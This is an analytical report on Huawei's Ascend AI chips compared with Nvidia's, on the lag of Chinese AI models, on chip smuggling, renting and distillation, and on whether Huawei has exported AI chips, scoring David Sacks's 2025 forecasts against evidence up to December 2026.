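Software can greatly affect how much the same hardware produces. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which each chip in an Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens per second with one program for running models and 9,228 with another, at the same speed for each user. This nearly fivefold difference is larger than the one between the peak 16-bit speeds of the B200 and the 910C.

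Chips rarely reach their peak speeds because their arithmetic units often wait for data from memory or other chips. Even when only multiplying large tables of numbers, the H100 reaches just 70 to 75 percent of its peak, according to Blablová and Rahman. They put the 910C at about 80 percent of its peak in DeepSeek's test, but they calculated this using 60 percent of the H100's theoretical peak. Using 60 percent of the H100's measured speed instead gives 56 to 60 percent of the 910C's peak. The share is lower still when thousands of chips train a model together. Huawei reported about 30 percent for a carefully tuned training run on roughly 6,000 Ascends, as Cunningham notes.

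By Blablová and Rahman's dates, Nvidia introduced CUDA 12 years before Huawei introduced CANN. Far more programmers have used and improved CUDA. Developers often complain that CANN crashes and has poor documentation. Huawei has sent engineers to large customers, including Baidu and Tencent, to help them convert programs written for CUDA.

CANN could improve quickly, because export controls give Chinese AI companies a strong reason to find its faults and help fix them. Huawei made all of CANN open source at the end of 2025, and by the summer of 2026 more than 3,500 developers a month were active in the project, according to 陶. Huawei also added circuits to the Ascend 950 that support CUDA's style of programming, even though they take up space on an already smaller die. Epoch AI nevertheless considers CANN years behind.

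### Why training is harder to move

To run a finished model for many users, a company makes several copies and divides the users among them, so if a chip fails, only the users of one copy have to wait. Engineers can also adapt the finished model to the hardware. For example, DeepSeek trains its models in FP8 but converts them to 8-bit integers to run on the 910C. Zuo and colleagues found that the converted R1 was about as accurate as DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks.

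Training requires much closer coordination. The chips process batches of text, calculate how each weight should change and combine these changes before the next step. One slow chip can hold up thousands of others, and a failure can force the whole group to restart from the last saved version. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 Nvidia chips, training was interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Errors in low-precision arithmetic can also spoil a training run, so engineers have to check new software and number formats carefully.

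Training also needs more arithmetic for each byte read from memory than running models does, and Nvidia's lead is largest in arithmetic. Cunningham estimates that one B300 does the work of three to five Ascends when running models, and eight to ten when training a leading model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July 2026 that 16,000 Huawei chips equalled about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. That four-to-one ratio fits Cunningham's estimate for running models, but would be far too favourable to Huawei for training.

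### What Chinese companies have done with Ascend

DeepSeek's record shows the same divide. According to Epoch AI, it tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. It adapted its next major model, V4, to Ascend before releasing a preview in April 2026. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of V4's training, but it is unclear which part.

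The uncertainty matters because training has two main stages. In pre-training, which needs the most computing power, a model learns from trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then refines its behaviour, and much of this work is generating answers with the model and scoring them. In June 2026 a team led by Huawei reported that it had post-trained DeepSeek's model with 1.6 trillion parameters (mainly weights) on about 1,000 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). This does not show that Ascend could have handled the pre-training.

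DeepSeek's plans for running models on Ascend are much larger. It intends to install 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, which is ten times as many Huawei chips as Liang reportedly said it had been allocated, and half of all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. On 1 December DeepSeek also released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run models on Ascend. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that DeepInfer users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received 138 tokens per second. These are good speeds for a commercial service, but judging Ascend's efficiency would also require the number of chips used.

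In September 2026, The Straits Times reported that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese companies still relied largely on Nvidia for training. But DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

Other companies have already completed large training runs on Chinese chips. The largest well-documented run produced LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that the delivery company Meituan trained on more than 50,000 chips. The technology site TechRadar presented the run as proof that Huawei's chips can train frontier-scale models, those comparable to the world's most advanced. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks* that the model beat one of Google's models on some programming tests.

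There are two problems with treating LongCat as that proof. Meituan did not name the chip, and Cunningham infers that it was Huawei's 910B or something similar from Meituan's statement that it had less memory than an H800. The model's size also overstates the computing used to train it, since it uses only about 48 billion of its parameters for each token. Training took about 10²⁵ operations (six times 48 billion parameters times 35 trillion tokens of text), a tenth of the threshold people often use for frontier models. That threshold is crude, and Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, needed only a little more than twice as much computing as LongCat. But LongCat scores well below the leading models in independent tests.

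The clearest case of training entirely on Ascend is Xing4.1-Preview, which China Telecom released in early December 2026. Huawei said that China Telecom trained it on 8,192 Ascend chips (Yicai, *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview*, 2026), and Chi and Xu identify the chips as 910Cs. The model has 285 billion parameters and uses 17 billion for each token, about a third as many as LongCat uses, so it is not a frontier-scale model either.

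By early December 2026, therefore, no company had clearly shown that it had trained a frontier-scale model wholly on Ascend. Doing so may soon be possible. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs could pre-train a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on how well the system runs. The same number of B300s could theoretically do it in about five days. The final run may account for only a fifth or less of the computing needed to develop such a model, so a company would need a large group of Ascends for many months.

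## Why Chinese AI models trail by less than Chinese chips

In early December 2026 the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best American models, while Huawei's newest chip was about four years behind Nvidia in arithmetic speed. Sacks treated progress in the two fields as connected, citing DeepSeek's success in June 2025 as a sign that China was advancing despite the export controls. DeepSeek's models were only months behind, but the company had trained them on Nvidia chips, so their quality is weak evidence about Huawei's chips.

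### What DeepSeek's success is evidence of

DeepSeek's R1 came close to the best American models more than two years after the first broad controls on chips. The controls had therefore not stopped China from building good models, but this does not show that Chinese chips were nearly as good as American ones. A company can get the computing it needs for a good model from foreign chips or from a larger number of weak ones, and better training methods can reduce the amount it needs.

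China's lag in AI models is only loosely linked to its lag in chips. By Cunningham's estimates for a model like Kimi K3, a developer with 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would finish the final training run only about 44 days later than one with as many Nvidia B300s, even though the Ascends are about a tenth as fast. The delay to the whole project would be longer, but still months rather than years. However, few Chinese companies could get that many Ascends.

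Sacks's remark that China was adept at getting round the controls makes DeepSeek even weaker evidence about chip design. If Chinese companies were obtaining American chips, their models mainly reflect the quality of those chips. If he meant that Chinese engineers had learned to do without American chips, DeepSeek was a poor example, because its attempt to train R2 on Ascend chips failed.

### How far behind the models are

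The longest record of the model gap comes from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Every top-scoring model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent and much lower figure. It covers only open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and measures each one's lag from the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored as high. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Epoch AI's average is higher partly because it includes the wide gaps of earlier years.

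Raschka also compares open models with proprietary ones, not strictly China with the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so Chinese companies led in open-weight models by about three months.

Neither measure captures models that companies have built but not released. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, scored 145 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o3 scored higher and came out almost seven months earlier, in April, but OpenAI had announced it the previous December. Counting from the announcement would make the lag more than ten months. Epoch also gives K2 Thinking's score a margin of error of about two points either way. The highest American score rose by about one point a month between April and November 2025, so that error could change the lag by about two months in either direction.

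Sacks's estimate of the model gap grew over the year. In June 2025 he put it at three to six months, which fits R1's 130 days. A year later, again arguing that overregulation could cost the United States its lead, he said the country was only six to nine months ahead (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put the gap at six to 18 months and blamed limited computing power rather than a lack of talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). These spoken estimates may reflect more than benchmark scores, but neither man is known to have explained how he reached his.

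The gap looks smallest when expressed as a percentage. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, put the best Chinese models only 3 percent behind their American rivals in benchmark scores, down from about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. 金融界's *彭博：DeepSeek新模型发力，中美顶尖AI跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) gives the example of LiveBench, a test on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Put another way, DeepSeek's model lost 14 percent more points than Anthropic's (18.9 compared with 16.6). A percentage gap on a test that the best models have nearly mastered cannot be converted into months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that every benchmark suits the models of a particular era and that no single set of benchmarks can measure the gap over several years.

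### Why a month means more in models

Chinese AI models trail by less than Chinese chips partly because both gaps are measured in time. Models improve much faster than chips, so the same performance ratio corresponds to a shorter lag.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task a model can complete, judged by the time a skilled person would need. The best proprietary models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models could, and the length was doubling every 5.5 months. The lag formula gives a lag of 4.4 months, which is also Mozilla's figure.

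For chips, a ratio of 1.74 would mean a lag of about 14 months at the pace Nvidia improved from the A100 to the H100. Nvidia's B300 is 4.5 times as fast as Huawei's 950DT at FP8, and a model that trailed by a factor of 4.5 in task length would be only about a year behind. The comparison is rough because task length and arithmetic speed are different things, but it suggests that a four-year lag in chips and a lag of a few months in models reflect performance gaps that are closer in size than the lags themselves.

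### Getting more from less computing

Chinese developers have also needed surprisingly little computing to train their models. The table combines Epoch AI's scores with its estimates of the number of operations used in training. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training operations (10²⁴) | Epoch AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139.3 |
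| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 350 | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 33 | 141.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 | 141.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |

The updated R1 scored as high as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth of the computing. The first R1 slightly outscored Grok 3 with little more than a hundredth of the computing, though Grok 3 seems to have used an unusually large amount for its score.

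One of the main ways Chinese labs save computing is the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. As Cunningham explains, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion of them per token, activating 16 of its 896 experts. He estimates that Meituan's LongCat-2.0 would have needed 33 times as much computing if all its parameters had been active for every token. DeepSeek also saves computing and memory by training in FP8, an 8-bit number format.

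American companies can use these methods too. Seven months after the first R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reached about the same score with a similar amount of computing. American companies can also combine the methods with many more chips, as GPT-5's lead over K2 Thinking suggests. The computing estimates leave out failed experiments and the computing that went into other companies' models. The second omission matters if a developer trained partly on those models' answers.

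### Evasion, workarounds and Chinese chips

"Adept at evading export controls" can describe three different things. Smuggling restricted chips into China breaks US law. Buying chips before a ban, buying versions that Nvidia designed to fit the rules and renting chips abroad have generally been lawful. Only the third, replacing American chips with Chinese ones, is direct evidence of progress in Chinese chips. Even these replacements are not all entirely Chinese, because many of Huawei's 910Cs contain dies that TSMC made despite the restrictions on Huawei.

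DeepSeek, for example, bought its H800s lawfully. Nvidia could sell that chip in China until October 2023, and a chip remains useful for years after the government bans further sales. Nvidia then sold Chinese companies the H20, a weaker chip that complied with the new rules. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 of the stronger H200s entered mainland China in the eleven months after Trump allowed their sale.

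Renting chips became more important. It was generally lawful as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Moonshot got most of its Nvidia computing this way and relied on it to train Kimi K3. Kimi K3, the Chinese model closest to the American frontier in the summer of 2026, therefore owed much to American chips outside China. SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may also lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from China.

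Renting and smuggling give a developer the same computing power, but the US government has more control over rented chips. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) notes that the government can monitor what Chinese companies do with rented chips and cut off access almost at once. It can do neither with a chip it does not know about in a Chinese data centre. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of the AI computing power available to China.

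### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, may have used both routes. According to Grunewald, it reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. American officials suspect that some of the chips ended up in China, which Megaspeed denies.

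The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025, the month of Sacks's interview, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected it. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Department of Justice (2026), a joint statement with the Commerce Department, confirmed this timeline on 17 November. The departments promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" but mentioned no charges against Megaspeed.

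The main evidence of smuggling is that Nvidia's audit in late 2025 located about 86,000 of Megaspeed's chips but not the other 50,000. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of them, without saying how many it had found there. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having any Megaspeed hardware. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) instead describes the 50,000 as a shortfall in the count Nvidia gave US officials of sales through its hardware partners. If that is right, the gap would be a record-keeping failure rather than missing chips that could be in China.

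Stanciuc also cites a Bloomberg report that, according to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025. Nvidia says it had stopped all sales to the company five months earlier. This suggests Nvidia could not fully control where its chips went, but the records show these chips arriving in Malaysia, not China.

In its defence, Megaspeed says inspections by the Commerce Department, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). The company made that statement in December 2025, and the American criminal investigation was still open almost a year later.

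The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reported that the United States is investigating Megaspeed over chip exports. The existence of an investigation does not establish where the chips are.

Even if all 50,000 chips went to China, most of Megaspeed's known chips stayed outside China. The company would be a better example of how much computing Chinese companies could rent than of how much they smuggled.

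### How many chips reached China illegally

Other cases suggest smuggling on a larger scale. The Justice Department said in November 2026 that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. In one of the later cases, the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses the owner of a Californian company of sending servers worth that amount to China. Grunewald also cites a report that the former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips through Chinese companies, though Megaspeed's purchases may include some of these chips.

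These are allegations, but together they count against Sacks's claim in June 2025 that server racks are easy to check on because they are so large and heavy. Nvidia had trouble accounting for tens of thousands of chips at a single customer.

The highest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis. On 12 November 2026, Patel and colleagues wrote that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity had ended up in China, not counting the versions Nvidia designed to fit the rules. Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack uses two kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would supply about 750,000 chips, with roughly the computing power of 1.9 million H100s. That is about twice what Huawei will produce in all of 2026. The total computing power would be smaller if many of the chips were older models, which do less work per watt.

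The figure comes from a private model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. On 4 December Nanos and colleagues published trade statistics to support it. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it was first shipped. A server sent from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's.

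The mismatch shows that many servers reach China through other countries, but not that these shipments are illegal. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that such mismatches are normal and that the customs category includes ordinary servers, which companies may freely sell to China. They infer the presence of AI chips from the price, because shipments from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than an ordinary server costs.

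That is a reasonable inference, but we can't tell from it which chip was sold or whether the seller had a licence. Legal sales probably explain only a small part of the total. If Grunewald's 40,000 H200s were sold in eight-chip servers at $400,000 per server, they would be worth $2 billion, compared with the $11 billion or more that SemiAnalysis finds in the 2026 data. But at that price $11 billion would buy only about 220,000 chips, which would need around 0.4 gigawatts. The published statistics therefore make large-scale smuggling likely, but most of the 1.5-gigawatt figure depends on data that outsiders cannot check.

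### Distillation

Chinese developers can also benefit from American computing without using American chips, through distillation. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers, which doesn't require the stronger model's weights. The stronger model's developer has already paid for the experiments and computing that made those answers good, so the other developer can give its model some of the same skills for much less money.

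Chip controls do not cover distillation. It is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competing models in their terms of use. In September 2026 both companies began to police it much more aggressively. According to Parekh, Chinese researchers say the companies' newest models put a kind of statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts.

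Nobody has published a good measurement of how much Chinese models owe to distillation. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they derive from the United States. They single out distillation because its influence is plausibly large and American companies could act against it. They think today's lag is a poor guide to how fast China could advance without American models to learn from.

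### A gap of nine months?

In internal discussions in October 2026, DeepSeek's researchers estimated that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could widen from about 3–6 months to nine months if distillation became impossible, according to The Information's report, as relayed by Parekh. By that estimate, distillation is worth three to six months of progress. The researchers know their own methods well, but their forecast was informal and reached the public second-hand.

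News reports have since linked the nine months to all the recent restrictions, although the researchers considered only distillation. The gap could therefore grow further if Chinese companies also lose access to rented and smuggled chips. A US crackdown had made smuggling harder by late 2025, and in November 2026 the US government began requiring licences for much of the chip rental in Southeast Asia. Moonshot has dropped a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Nvidia has announced that it is halting all sales to China.

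The effect could also be smaller, because developers can still improve their training methods and Huawei plans faster chips for 2027. Mozilla found that the length of task open-weight models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for proprietary ones, though Chinese developers achieved this while they still had access to American chips and models. Existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence, until about mid-February 2027. Chinese models released this winter may therefore still depend heavily on rented Nvidia chips, and if the new rule widens the gap, that would appear mainly in later models.

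## Whether Huawei has exported AI chips

By early December 2026, Huawei had offered AI chips to buyers in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Egypt, and had begun renting computing power to foreign customers. No foreign buyer had publicly confirmed receiving a shipment, though Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, had said the company was supplying a few customers abroad. Whether Sacks was right that Huawei might soon export its chips therefore depends on what counts as an export.

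### What would count as an export

An offer to a foreign buyer is the weakest evidence of exports, because it shows only that Huawei wants to export. A signed contract also shows that a foreign buyer accepts the price and the political risk. Huawei has exported a chip, in the ordinary sense, once the hardware has left China for a customer. A foreign data centre running on Ascend chips would also show that the customer can use them. Huawei can also keep its chips in China and sell foreigners access to them over the internet.

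TechSpot paraphrased Sacks as saying that Huawei could soon begin "exporting its hardware", which most naturally means delivering chips abroad. But Sacks was worried about American companies losing customers, and a customer who rents computing power on Huawei's Ascend chips may rent less from a cloud provider that uses Nvidia chips. The US government's rule of November 2026 treats renting out computing power much like selling chips, and by the same logic Huawei's cloud sales to foreigners are a kind of export.

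Sacks gave no date, so "soon" also needs a time limit. A year is fairly generous for a product Huawei was already making in volume, and that year ended in June 2026.

### The warning of May 2025

A month before the interview, the Trump administration warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910C chip anywhere in the world could violate US export rules. Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports*, explains that the warning rests on extraterritorial authority, the power the United States claims to regulate a sale between two other countries.

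The United States used the same kind of authority in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC. The 910C is an obvious target because many 910Cs contain TSMC dies made despite that ban. The warning predates the 950 series, but similar reasoning could apply to a 950 if SMIC made its dies with American equipment.

It is unclear how the United States would punish a foreign government that ignored the warning. Stan wrote that, as of September 2026, no government had publicly defied it. A country that also wants Nvidia chips has the most to lose, because the US government could refuse licences for them.

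The warning also makes Sacks's forecast harder to judge. His own government was trying to prevent the exports he predicted, so a lack of exports would not show that Huawei was unable to sell its chips.

### Offers in 2025 and early 2026

In 2025 Huawei tried to sell a couple of thousand chips to buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia but completed no deal, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* (Stan, 2026). It offered only its second-best model because it could not make enough of its best, the 910C. Every four hours that year, Nvidia sold about as many chips as Huawei had offered, so even a successful sale would not have noticeably reduced Nvidia's share of the world market.

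Huawei also promoted its upcoming 950 chips at an event in South Korea in 2025, but this had not led to a confirmed sale by late August 2026. Stan wrote at that time that Huawei had spent more than a year trying to sell Ascend chips abroad without completing a deal.

Plans for Latin America were at an even earlier stage. In June 2026 Mark Chen, who runs Huawei's cloud business there, said the company was considering deploying Ascend chips in the region (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). If Huawei installed them in its own data centres, this would count as a foreign data centre in operation, but not as a sale of chips.

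### The Egyptian tender

The best-documented offer is to Egypt. In August 2026 Huawei bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, which wanted them for military, surveillance and other official uses, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. Huawei offered 1,408 of its Ascend 950 chips for training models and another 600 chips, either 950s or older 910Bs, for two clusters that would run finished models. It expected to finish the work in 12 months. Bloomberg's reporter had seen documents and spoken to people familiar with the bid, so these numbers are fairly reliable.

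The order would have been small. If all 2,008 chips were 950DTs, they would do as much 8-bit arithmetic as about 450 of Nvidia's B300s, which fits Stan's estimate of a few hundred top Nvidia processors. At $20,000 to $32,000 per chip, the price range discussed earlier, the order would cost between $40 million and $64 million.

Adeli (2026) notes in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* that the sale would be the first known export of Huawei's most advanced Ascend chips. Stan thinks a completed sale would also prove that foreign customers want the chips and that Huawei can now supply them.

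The US State Department reacted by trying to put together a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before China's president, Xi Jinping, arrived in Cairo on 1 September. During the visit, Xi and Egypt's president agreed to expand cooperation on AI. After Xi left, Egypt's communications minister met a group of American data centre developers, and Egypt soon announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt AI data centre that would use Nvidia technology. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) treats this as an American victory.

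It was a setback for Huawei, but it does not prove that Huawei lost the tender. The American project is much larger than the one Huawei bid for, and Lee does not say it replaces the government data centres. A 200-megawatt site could power roughly 100,000 Blackwell chips at two kilowatts each. A billion dollars would buy only 25,000 of them at $40,000 each, even if the buildings cost nothing, so the announced sum probably covers only a first stage or leaves out most of the chips. Egypt could also buy from both sides. In mid-September The Straits Times still named Egypt as a market Huawei was exploring, and by early December there was no public sign that anyone had won the tender.

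### Malaysia's study of the 910C

On 7 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei's chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project meant to give the country more control over its national data. Deccan Chronicle carried the story as *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Stan pointed out that no foreign government had openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones before.

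Malaysia was studying the 910C, the chip named in the American warning, rather than the 950, which Huawei was still making in limited numbers. Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, noted that the number of chips was unclear and that Malaysia had not announced a supplier. The order could have been several times as large as Egypt's. If Malaysia spent half of the MYR2 billion on chips at $32,000 each, it would get about 7,700.

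On 18 November, the day before the new American licensing rule took effect, Malaysia said that data centres in the country must comply with US rules on AI chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The statement was probably about American chips, so it does not show what Malaysia will do about Huawei. But it suggests that the government did not want a conflict with the United States over chips.

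CNA puts investment in Malaysia's data centres since 2021 at nearly $100 billion, about 200 times the budget of the project for which the country was considering Huawei. Many such data centres need American chips, which the new rule makes harder to get. There was no public sign of a contract with Huawei by early December.

### Has Huawei delivered any chips abroad?

The only evidence of deliveries comes from Huawei itself. In September 2026 Xu said the company could not make enough Ascend chips even for China and was not planning to expand abroad for now. But he also said it was supplying a limited number of foreign customers, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), which relays a report by The Register.

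Xu had little reason to invent these deliveries, because he was explaining why Huawei would not threaten Nvidia outside China for a while. But ServerNews does not name any customer or country, or give the number or model of the chips. "Supplying" might mean selling cloud services rather than chips.

His remark is also hard to reconcile with Stan's statement a month earlier that nobody had confirmed any Ascend exports. The deliveries may have started in September, or Huawei may have kept them quiet because of the American warning. Or the chips may have been older models, since Adeli calls only exports of the most advanced ones unprecedented. Huawei has probably delivered some Ascend chips abroad, but there is no sign that it has delivered many.

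### Computing power for foreign customers

Huawei has made more visible progress in selling access to its chips. In November 2026, a cluster of Ascend 950DTs for foreign customers began operating in Shantou, a port city in southern China. Huawei and several other Chinese companies developed the project, which cost 1 billion yuan ($150 million), according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Even the whole budget would have bought only about 4,700 chips at $32,000 each.

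Chinese companies call this "token export". A foreign user sends a request to China, a model runs on Ascend chips there, and the user gets back the model's output tokens. The cluster is next to a landing station for China Telecom's undersea cables, which keeps the distance short. A signal takes about 40 milliseconds to make the round trip through 4,000 kilometres of cable, which is roughly enough to reach Singapore. Users of DeepSeek's Ascend software already wait several times as long for the first token, so the extra delay would matter little to most of them.

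Huawei Cloud has a broader service, which customers can use to train models as well as run them. It started selling access to Ascend 950 clusters to customers in China on 30 September 2026 and to customers abroad on 30 November, as planned, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says it designed the service to keep a training run going for 40 days and to recover from a failure within ten minutes.

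Neither TechNode nor IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026) reports where the chips for Huawei Cloud's foreign customers are. China is the most likely place for most of them, because chips are in short supply and Xu said Huawei was not planning to expand abroad. If some are in data centres outside China, Huawei has exported hardware without selling it. The service opened to foreigners only five days before this account ends, so it is too early to know how many customers it has.

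Keeping the chips in China lets Huawei offer Chinese companies any computing power that foreign customers do not use, whereas it could not easily get back chips it had sold to Egypt. This arrangement also lets foreign customers try Ascend without buying a data centre or hiring people who know Huawei's software.

The arrangement suits some buyers much better than others. A company that wants cheap answers from a Chinese model may not care where the chips are. Malaysia wants to keep national data under its own control, and sending the data to Shantou would defeat that purpose. Egypt would have a similar problem with military data. Renting may not remove the legal risk, because the American warning covered using Ascend chips as well as buying them.

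### What held exports back

Xu attributes the lack of exports to Huawei's inability to meet demand even in China. Shilov (2026) reported the same reason on 21 September in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huawei's price rises suggest that the shortage is real, and Epoch AI attributes the shortage mainly to a lack of memory.

The shortage explains why Huawei has not tried to sell hundreds of thousands of chips abroad, but it cannot fully explain why Huawei did not complete even a small sale. If Huawei makes 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, the 2,008 chips for Egypt would be about half a day's production. DeepSeek alone plans to install 80 times as many. Huawei must also have thought that it could spare these chips, since it offered them.

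American pressure is a more likely reason in Egypt and Malaysia. The United States had a better product to offer Egypt as well as a warning, and it is hard to tell which mattered more. Malaysia's government was considering the same chip that the United States had warned about, and the country's data centre industry depended on American goodwill. But neither government has said publicly that it turned Huawei down because of the United States, and talks about large data centres often take longer than a few months even without pressure.

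Demand for Huawei's chips is harder to measure. Huawei found no buyers for the chips it offered in 2025, even though a couple of thousand would have been a cheap way for a Gulf state to try a second supplier. Some of the most likely customers could also get better chips. Lee writes that in November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized chip exports to two large state-backed AI companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia. She describes China's technology business in the Middle East as broad but shallow. Chinese companies have signed dozens of agreements in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since 2018, but the largest with a published value is a joint venture worth $206 million, and much of the work is in surveillance and smart cities.

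By 2026, other countries were at least seriously interested in Huawei's AI chips. Egypt considered a Huawei bid, and Malaysia leaned towards Huawei despite the warning. IT Reseller, also relaying The Register, reports strong demand in Southeast Asia and the United Arab Emirates, which Xu attributes to customers wanting more than one supplier. As the seller, Xu has an interest in saying so. Russia may also be a customer, since sanctions prevent it from buying American AI chips and it is on good terms with China.

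The most likely explanation is that different obstacles mattered at different times. In 2025 Huawei had few good chips to offer, and buyers had little reason to risk trouble with the United States for an inferior one. In 2026 it had better chips and more interested buyers, but the United States intervened in the most prominent case and Chinese customers wanted nearly everything Huawei could make. These cases are too few to settle the separate question of whether export controls push foreign buyers towards Huawei.

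### Scoring the forecast

The table gives the result under each definition, first for a one-year reading of "soon" and then for the whole period since the interview.

| What counts as an export | By June 2026 | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An offer to a foreign buyer | Yes | Yes |
| A signed contract | None known | None public, though Xu's remark implies some agreements |
| Chips delivered abroad | None confirmed | Probably a few, by Xu's account |
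| A foreign data centre running on Ascend | None known | None known |
| Computing power sold to foreigners from chips in China | None known | On sale since November from Shantou |

Sacks was right that Huawei would offer AI chips abroad, but this was easy to predict. Huawei approached foreign buyers in 2025, and if it had started by June, he was describing something that was already happening.

If "soon" means within a year, Sacks was probably wrong that Huawei would deliver chips abroad. Huawei may have made unreported deliveries before June 2026, but Stan found none that anyone had confirmed by late August. If "soon" means within 18 months, Sacks was probably right, although the only evidence is one second-hand remark by a Huawei executive.

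The sale of computing power came 17 months after the interview and is the only kind of export discussed here with a known date and place. Sacks deserves some credit if he meant that American companies would face Chinese competition abroad, but less if he meant hardware exports, as TechSpot's paraphrase suggests.

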